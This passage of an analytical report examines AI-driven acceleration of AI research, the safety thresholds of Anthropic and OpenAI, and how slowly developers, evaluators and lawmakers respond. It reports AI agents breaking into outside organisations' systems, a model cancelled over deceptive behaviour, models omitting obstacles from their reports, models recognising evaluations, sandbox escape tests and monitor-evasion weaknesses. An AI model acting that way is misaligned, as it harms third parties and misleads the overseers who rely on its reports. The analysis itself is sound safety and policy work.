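Cotra estimates that an overall doubling would require an uplift of four to nine times, or about ten times after allowing for research getting harder once the easy improvements are gone. She compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to researchers thinking, reading, typing and doing everything else ten times faster. Giving each researcher nine assistants would help less, because the assistants would need supervision and get in each other's way. Cotra works at METR but was not part of this project and has not seen the unredacted report.

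In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees using the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra finds the 12-fold figure surprisingly close to her own estimate.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The developers in METR's first trial of coding tools also overestimated how much AI helped them.

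Even accurate reports of speed can exaggerate the value of the extra work. METR (2026) surveyed AI users separately about speed and value, because people often use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that were not worth doing before. Suppose an engineer finishes a day's essential work by lunchtime and spends the afternoon on charts that would have taken a working week by hand. The engineer has done six days' work in one, but if the charts were of little use, the day was worth only slightly more than an ordinary one.

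#### Counting code

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. For example, if coding counts for a third of research in a model like Cotra's, eight times as much code doubles research output, because the cube root of eight is two.

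Kwa presents this as his own view and says others at METR disagree. The assumption of equal quality is doubtful, given how little of the extra code in Demirer and colleagues' study led to new releases. Even if Kwa is right, a twofold uplift would not be nearly enough to explain a doubling in the pace of progress. Under the assumptions in the table, it speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by a factor of 1.2. For a doubling, AI would also have to help a great deal with the parts of research other than coding, or coding would have to be a larger share of the work.

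The interviews provide some evidence that AI is contributing to AI research. Rodriguez reports that one Anthropic researcher credited AI with promising discoveries, which came from giving Claude many ideas at once and seeing which worked. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Researchers described only "signs of life" that it might do so soon.

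#### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic's automation index, published in September 2026, rates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution could affect the whole index.

The index measures a share of the work, not a speed-up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger speed-up would therefore have to come from AI helping people with work they still lead. METR's interviews suggest the same, as staff said AI sped up research mainly as an assistant. But the index rose very steeply over those six months, so this could change quickly.

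OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI chose the definition and measured the results itself, and its agents still failed more than half of the two- to four-hour research tasks in October, so "intern" seems generous. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

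In November, OpenAI published a study of how its models were speeding up research. Mother Jones considered the study's data richer than the public part of METR's report. According to Mother Jones, the study found only a small rise in the rate of progress on a measure similar to AECI. Many OpenAI employees nevertheless used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

These results weigh against the claim that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. OpenAI also has excellent coding models and uses them heavily, so its progress should have accelerated similarly. Anthropic may have had better internal models or used them better, but the simplest explanation is nostalgebraist's, that OpenAI had its big acceleration in 2024 and Anthropic had the same one later. AI could still have had a large effect at OpenAI, where progress might otherwise have slowed as research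 became harder, but OpenAI's result does make 80% look like a high guess.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's safety commitments as well as for forecasts. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans for more capable models, includes a capability threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

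Anthropic had trouble assessing this even before METR's visit. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought that the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that the overall argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

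The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report described the acceleration differently. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

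| Source, 2026 | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than a factor of two |
| Anthropic's private risk report, August | Just under two, with more than two plausible |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5, but no sustained doubling |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 on AECI, and about two overall |
| Anthropic's first filing for its stock market listing, November | "May imminently meet" the threshold |

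In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall. Describing a factor of 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate but unhelpful, since no measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

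After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already passed the policy's threshold, but its wording gives two reasons to hesitate. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, whereas METR used March 2024 to October 2025, a period it suspects was unusually slow for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than the rate in that period, the 1.9-fold speedup on AECI falls to about 1.6. The policy also doesn't specify whether AI has to cause the entire doubling or just most of the acceleration. On METR's guess of 80%, AI's own contribution is less than a factor of two.

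The threshold also counts progress that Anthropic expects. If the company knows its next models are much better, it could cross the threshold before any measurement shows a doubling. This makes the threshold more useful as a warning but harder to check for outsiders, who cannot see what the company expects.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, citing both the current speed of progress and what it expects from its next models. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had said on 5 November that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, its position on the threshold and new security measures.

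If the filing is as Rodriguez describes it, Anthropic moved from "less than a factor of two" to past its threshold in about three months. Research may really have accelerated in that time. But Anthropic had already called a doubling plausible in the private version of the August report, which means much of the change was in how it described the same uncertain evidence.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

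Growth becomes self-sustaining only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than rising difficulty slows it down, which is a separate condition from crossing the threshold. In a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement that METR introduced in July 2026, Cunningham and his co-authors modelled this condition and estimated that it had not yet been met. Naam reached the same conclusion in September.

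METR's findings are consistent with this. In the model above, a large one-off gain in labour speeds up progress, but the effect fades as research gets harder. Cotra notes that even sustaining double the old pace would require AI's uplift to keep growing, because Anthropic cannot hire any faster than before. Self-reported productivity gains rose from about sixfold to twelvefold in a few months, which is the sort of increase she has in mind, but these figures come from the Slack polls.

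Self-sustaining growth would eventually produce a line that keeps getting steeper. So far AECI shows a single change of slope, and nostalgebraist describes ordinary ECI scores for Anthropic as roughly straight before and after it. A year of sparse results is not enough to tell a straight line from one starting to curve upwards. METR saw signs of further increases in some growth rates, which favour a curve, but it cites them as a reason its main estimate might be too low, not as an established finding.

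The alarming forecasts assume that progress will keep accelerating. Rodriguez considers a future in which AI makes two years' worth of progress in one year, then the same amount in six months, three months and six weeks. If each step kept taking half as long as the last, all the remaining steps would fit into the 12 months after October 2026. Cotra likewise says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That pattern would require many successive halvings, but Anthropic's data show at most one, which might be partly due to reasoning training.

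A shortage of some other input could also weaken the feedback. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more details. Zvi Mowshowitz takes the finding as a sign that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration, but the finding is about whether progress can continue, which requires much less than acceleration without limit.

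To settle the question, researchers would need to know how quickly AI's help with research grows and how quickly research gets harder. Anthropic has data relevant to both, but it redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimate by Cunningham and his co-authors still holds for the models that Anthropic trained after July.

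## How long developers, evaluators and legislators have taken to respond

Developers, evaluators and legislators leave dated records of what they noticed and when they acted, so their delays are easier to measure than AI capabilities. These delays range from one day to more than five years.

### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous ability the company tracks. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have made the risk of severe harm small enough. A model that reaches Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical roughly when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack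 on them when given only a general goal.

| Date | OpenAI's conclusion | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex may be High | Safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced features, action against abusers |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra may be Critical | Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, stricter isolation, a pause for work that did not yet meet the new rules |
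| 1 September 2026 | Astra is Critical | More reliable refusals, monitoring that can stop a task, advanced cyber work limited to a few testers |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are Critical | Stricter default limits on cyber requests, a central system that can stop internal tasks |

In the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI predicted that models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". About 11 weeks later, it applied the safeguards for that threshold early, to GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's list of the safeguards, which the company called its most comprehensive set to date.

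OpenAI had also used a forecast to start work on stronger biology safeguards before it had proof that its models had reached the High level. It set out its plans in June 2025, as its models approached that level, and first treated a release as High in biology the following month.

Only 208 days passed between the High and Critical announcements. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and it released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get round the restrictions on cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold.

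That is a large improvement in a short time, but an 8.5% success rate is still high when a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The real figure should be lower, because OpenAI also runs classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests) and applies tighter limits to suspicious accounts.

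The safeguards for development were less ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had focused its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest internal work and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. The company widened its monitoring after a serious incident in July, and again on 7 August when it realised that Astra might be Critical. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold because they did not meet the new security rules.

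Stopping those jobs was consistent with the framework. But Astra may have had the ability for some time before 7 August, when OpenAI recognised that the model might be Critical.

The November release is harder to judge. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI put cyber capabilities on open sale only two weeks after limiting comparable ones to approved security teams. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened the default limits, so much that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Customers can therefore buy the models without getting everything they can do, provided the limits hold. In early tests, both new models resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had to adjust their refusals.

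GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. GPT-5.3-Codex was below that level nine months earlier, though an unreleased model could have reached it sooner. Before using GPT-6.2 Astra more widely inside the company, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

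### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as an attempt to handle risks that do not exist when the policy is written but could emerge rapidly.

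Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the promise in October 2024. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with commitments that depend on what competitors do. The strongest of these apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
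|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in developing a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
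| A competitor with weak safeguards is level or ahead | No commitment to delay |

The last row, which follows from the other three, is the main change. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In February it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

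Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken promise. Some also conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

The new wording makes a pause slower to trigger. Anthropic used to need only an assessment of its own models and safeguards, but now it also needs strong evidence about its competitors'. It expects that in many cases it will not have enough information.

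The rewrite also added deadlines for disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it concludes that a model it has started using internally poses significant extra risks, it has 30 days to explain how the model changes the analysis. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, but says they are not hard commitments.

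Anthropic's policy now changes about as often as its models do. The company took 13 months to go from version 1.0 to 2.0, but in 2026 it followed version 3.0 with three more versions between 2 April and 26 May, and another in July. Revising a policy this way lets a company fix a badly worded rule much faster than a legislature can, but it also lets the company change a threshold it is close to crossing. In July, Anthropic reworded the acceleration threshold, the month before it reported on whether its research had reached that threshold.

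### How long incidents took to come to light

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed breaches from its own tests, and OpenAI had another incident in September.

| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Public disclosure | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
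| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | Alert on 19 July, link established on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Stopped tests, paused some training, published a full report on 26 August |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| An OpenAI research model gets limited internet access | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |

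OpenAI did not notice what had happened at Hugging Face until an alert came eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it disclosed its involvement the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen related behaviour in late May. The leaders who dealt with a connected security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant it was. About eight weeks passed between the May observations and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

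OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products had, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Its later tests suggest that the safeguards on those products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI was assessing its own systems, but if it is right, the delay was in applying existing safeguards internally and had little to do with inventing new ones.

OpenAI has since set itself limits much shorter than eight days. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. However, the first 30 minutes start only when the monitoring detects something, so they do not limit how long a model could go unnoticed. The checks use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor.

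Anthropic's response time is less clear. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest breach to April and the disclosure to 30 July, so at least one breach was not made public for three months or more. Anthropic may not have known about it for most of that time.

Other cases also took months to find. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a wide review of what its models had been doing. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

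### Pauses in training and a cancelled release

OpenAI stopped some of its work three times in 2026 and cancelled one major release:

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks after the July attack | Resumed |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed |
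| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported as cancelled in late September | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training. The company said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

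Outside checks have been slower. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

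The public also learned late that OpenAI had restarted training. The company had disclosed the pause within five days, but it resumed training on 1 October and did not announce this until 23 October. During those 22 days, anyone who took the pause as a sign of how the industry would behave was relying on outdated information.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety test stopping a product. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model four weeks earlier, so the good results for one version did not carry over to the next.

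OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, about seven weeks after the reported cancellation. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects. Cancelling one version therefore delayed the top model by weeks. Honesty remains a problem, because both GPT-6.2 models leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work more often than the model already on sale, GPT-6 Astra.

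### Safety tests that wear out

Developers can respond only to dangers that their tests detect, and the tests quickly become less useful. OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitBench to help decide whether Astra was Critical, and Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might also have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a replacement from 20 flaws made public between June and August 2026.

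GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on the replacement and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%, so it could still distinguish between the two models in November. The replacement probably won't stay useful for long either. Later models may train on data that includes discussion of its 20 flaws, and mastering just one more flaw adds five points to a model's score. Tests by the security company Irregular have more room to measure progress, since no model solved any of its 15 hardest challenges.

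METR's time-horizon suite had a similar problem. METR warned about its limits in May, and the new measurements with longer tasks came 196 days later, in November. Eighteen months after SWE-bench Verified was introduced, OpenAI judged that it no longer measured coding ability.

#### Models that recognise a test

When a benchmark is saturated, evaluators can at least see that they need a harder one. But if a model recognises when it is being tested, its safety score can look better with no obvious sign of a problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, that figure drops to 0.5%, although the model is no safer in real use.

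OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the earlier model already recognised evaluations very often, sometimes without showing it. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but he considers this a regression because similar scores are weaker evidence when models are better at recognising tests.

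This makes one of OpenAI's best results from September difficult to interpret. The company tested whether models would try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. The drop to zero could be due to better training or better recognition of the test. The tests still have some value, since they exposed problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, but a bad result is now much more informative than a good one.

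Anthropic declines in its own policy to guarantee that it can always rule out sabotage by its models, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

#### How often evaluators look

Some evaluators have shortened the time between assessments. The International AI Safety Report began as an annual publication, with its first full edition in January 2025. It added shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, on the grounds that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year, and published its second full edition in February 2026. The first gap between publications was about eight and a half months, and the later ones were each under three.

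In October 2024, Anthropic began carrying out comprehensive assessments for every six months of improvements made after a model's initial training, rather than every three. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritise frequent testing over other work. A fourfold increase in a model's effective compute could still trigger an assessment sooner. Rushed tests can be worse than infrequent ones, but Anthropic made the change just as progress was speeding up.

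### From proposal to enforcement

Legislators have taken the longest, though the range is wide. "Duties begin" in this table means the date when companies have to comply:

| Law | Proposed | Signed or in force | Duties begin | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 |
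| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the original text had no rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models. Negotiators added those rules later. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, including extra safety requirements for the most powerful models, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

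The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

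That amendment took eight months to go from proposal to law and came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline it moved. It also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The EU can therefore change AI law within about a year when it faces a deadline or when the harm is easy to define.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It took effect in January 2026, 12 months after it was introduced, which looks fast partly because the state had already tried once. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, the process took 23 months.

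California's SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from January 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois now has a law that requires audits from 2028, so the first compulsory audits will start about two years later than they would have under SB 1047.

Reporting rules work much faster once they are in force. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's limit will be 72 hours. But these periods start when the developer discovers or has good reason to suspect an incident. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, so a 72-hour limit would not have sped up the disclosure. It also would not have shortened the eight days before the alert.

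The United States also has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which took much less time. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The federal response was quick largely because it skipped the steps that make a rule binding. The accord can't be enforced in court, and Congress has not passed a comparable law.

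### Delays measured in doublings

A delay can be compared with AI progress by dividing it by the doubling time:

number of doublings = delay / doubling time

growth in time horizon = 2^(number of doublings)

The table uses four months, the best summary of METR's trend since 2024, and shows the older seven-month figure for comparison:

| Interval | Length | Doublings at 4 months | Growth | Doublings at 7 months |
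|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.09 | 1.06 times | 0.05 |
| METR's wait for longer tasks | 6.4 months | 1.6 | 3 times | 0.9 |
| OpenAI's move from High to Critical | 6.8 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 1 |
| SB 53, from proposal to duties | 12 months | 3 | 8 times | 1.7 |
| Longer EU postponement for high-risk systems | 16 months | 4 | 16 times | 2.3 |
| RAISE Act, from proposal to duties | 22 months | 5.5 | 45 times | 3.1 |
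| EU AI Act, from entry into force to fines for general-purpose models | 24 months | 6 | 64 times | 3.4 |

The choice of doubling time has little effect on growth over the shortest intervals but a large one over the longest. Over 24 months, growth is 64-fold with a four-month doubling time and 11-fold with a seven-month one. Recent measurements fit the four-month figure better.

Over the 63 months between the EU's proposal and its power to fine, the length of task that a model can complete would double about 12 times, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. This estimate uses a doubling time of seven months for the 32 months up to the start of 2024 and four months for the 31 months afterwards (32/7 + 31/4).

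These conversions assume that METR's tasks are a reasonable guide to the ability in question. For OpenAI's cyber levels, the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months is more relevant, and it gives 1.4 doublings between High and Critical instead of 1.7. It is much less clear that the figures apply to high-risk systems in the EU, many of which sort job applications or help read medical scans and have little to do with long software tasks. The rows that end in 2027 also assume the trend will continue until then.

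A rule can remain useful even while horizons grow 64-fold. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, makes as much sense for a strong model as for a weak one. Rules based on fixed numbers go out of date faster. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing power, so models just below either threshold will become more capable each year unless legislators or regulators lower it.

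## What underestimated progress implies for how early to act

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, it seems obvious that developers and governments should manage its risks sooner. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Progress was faster than the forecasts that people used to schedule safeguards.
2. Progress will probably be faster than the forecasts they use now.
3. The abilities that improved unexpectedly fast make serious harm more likely.
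4. Safeguards take long enough to prepare for the error to matter.
5. Starting early costs less than being late.

The scores of past forecasts help to test only the first two.

### From low forecasts to earlier action

A wrong forecast delays a safeguard only if somebody relied on the forecast. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics, but nobody had scheduled a safeguard around their estimate. The forecast that mattered for OpenAI's cyber safeguards was its own, and in November 2025 the company correctly predicted that its models would soon reach the High level of cyber capability.

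Some policy advice relies on an old trend. In 2026 Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, urged the US government to prepare for automated AI research, saying that time horizons were doubling every seven months. But the METR measurements they cited, from January, showed a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

Forecasters react to their mistakes, which makes past underestimates weaker evidence that the next forecast will also underestimate progress. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If someone adopts that date and then subtracts a year because forecasters usually underestimate progress, they are counting the same evidence twice.

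Unexpectedly fast progress on a benchmark does not necessarily create a risk. Scores on the small games of ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026 without putting anyone in danger. Progress in cybersecurity matters more for risk, because models beat both a forecast and an earlier trend in an ability that attackers can use. In the biology trial, by contrast, far fewer novices succeeded with AI than forecasters expected.

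Fast progress is a problem for slow institutions even if everyone forecasts it perfectly, because AI systems change so much while a law is being prepared. That speed is a reason to shorten lead times, and since forecasts can also be wrong, there is reason to leave a margin for error. Neither reason justifies spending much to guard against a harm that is unlikely to occur.

### The lead-time rule

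Let D be the doubling time, L the lead time of a safeguard and H the time horizon at which people need it. Over L months the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). To have the safeguard ready when the horizon reaches H, somebody must start work when the horizon is

H / 2^(L/D)

If a safeguard takes 12 months to prepare and must be ready when models can complete 40-hour tasks (about a working week), the time to start depends on how fast task length is growing. With a seven-month doubling time, work must start when models can complete tasks of about 12 hours. With a four-month doubling time, it must start when they can complete 5-hour tasks. The 40-hour threshold is only an illustration, as nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that point.

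| Doubling time planners assume | Actual doubling time | Horizon when work starts | When the safeguard is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 12 hours | On time |
| 7 months | 4 months | 12 hours | 5 months late |
| 4 months | 4 months | 5 hours | On time |
| 4 months | 7 months | 5 hours | 9 months early |

In the second row, the planners allow for 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings. At four months each, these take only 6.9 months, so the safeguard arrives 5.1 months after the threshold. By then the horizon is about 98 hours. In general,

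months late = L × (1 − actual D / assumed D)

The delay is proportional to the lead time. The same mistake about the doubling time makes a law that takes 24 months ten months late, but an emergency order that takes one month only 13 days late. Shortening the lead time therefore reduces the delay caused by forecasting errors, including those nobody has noticed yet.

The real record is close to the example. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can reportedly finish tasks about a working week long. A 12-month project started at Opus 4.6's release would end five months after Astra's release, and one started at Opus 4.5's release would end two months after it. The match is partly luck, because these horizons are very uncertain and come from different sets of tasks.

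Planning on the shorter doubling time also has a downside. If four months and seven months are equally likely, a measure timed for four months could come nine months early, while one timed for seven could come 5.1 months late. Assuming four months is the better choice if each month late does more than 1.75 times as much harm as each month early. That is probably true of a filter that inconveniences a few customers, but it is much less clear for a halt to all training, which could delay medical research.

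#### Where the rule misleads

Planners need to know the current horizon but usually know it only roughly. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, they start one doubling late, which is four months at the recent pace. Time spent on testing and publishing also adds to the lead time.

Growth may also speed up after work begins. Suppose the horizon is 5 hours when planners start, then doubles every four months for the first six months and every two months after that. It reaches 40 hours after nine months, so the safeguard is three months late even though the planners had the right doubling time when they began. Lifland and colleagues note that several of the simple extrapolations they used in November leave out this kind of acceleration.

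Progress can also come in jumps. Fist and Khan describe Claude Mythos as a marked jump in hacking skill. They cannot rule out that automated research would produce jumps of that size weekly or even daily. A single release could then pass both the starting point and the threshold.

The rule can also make people start too soon. A 40-hour horizon on tidy test problems doesn't mean a model can run a 40-hour attack on a well-defended company. Naam found that the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If the same is true of dangerous tasks, the danger comes later than the test score suggests.

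Finally, risk management rarely involves a single threshold or lead time. If the horizon doubles every four months, work on a filter that takes three months must start by the time the horizon reaches about 24 hours. Work on a law that takes 24 months must start at about 38 minutes. Models had passed that level by February 2025, and few legislators at that point would have known what the law should say.

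### Too early to know, too late to control

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks and about which safeguards work comes in slowly, as it did from the biology trial.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that when a technology is new, people can easily change its course but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, people understood the harm from car traffic only after cities had built suburbs where residents needed a car.

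The two dilemmas overlap, but faster research solves only one of them. Better tests can supply evidence sooner, but it may still become too late to act on it. With open-weight models, that can happen in a day. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes in its summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have come too early because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is strong for safety research but weaker for law, because legislators could have created reporting duties and emergency powers in 2023 without a capable model to study.

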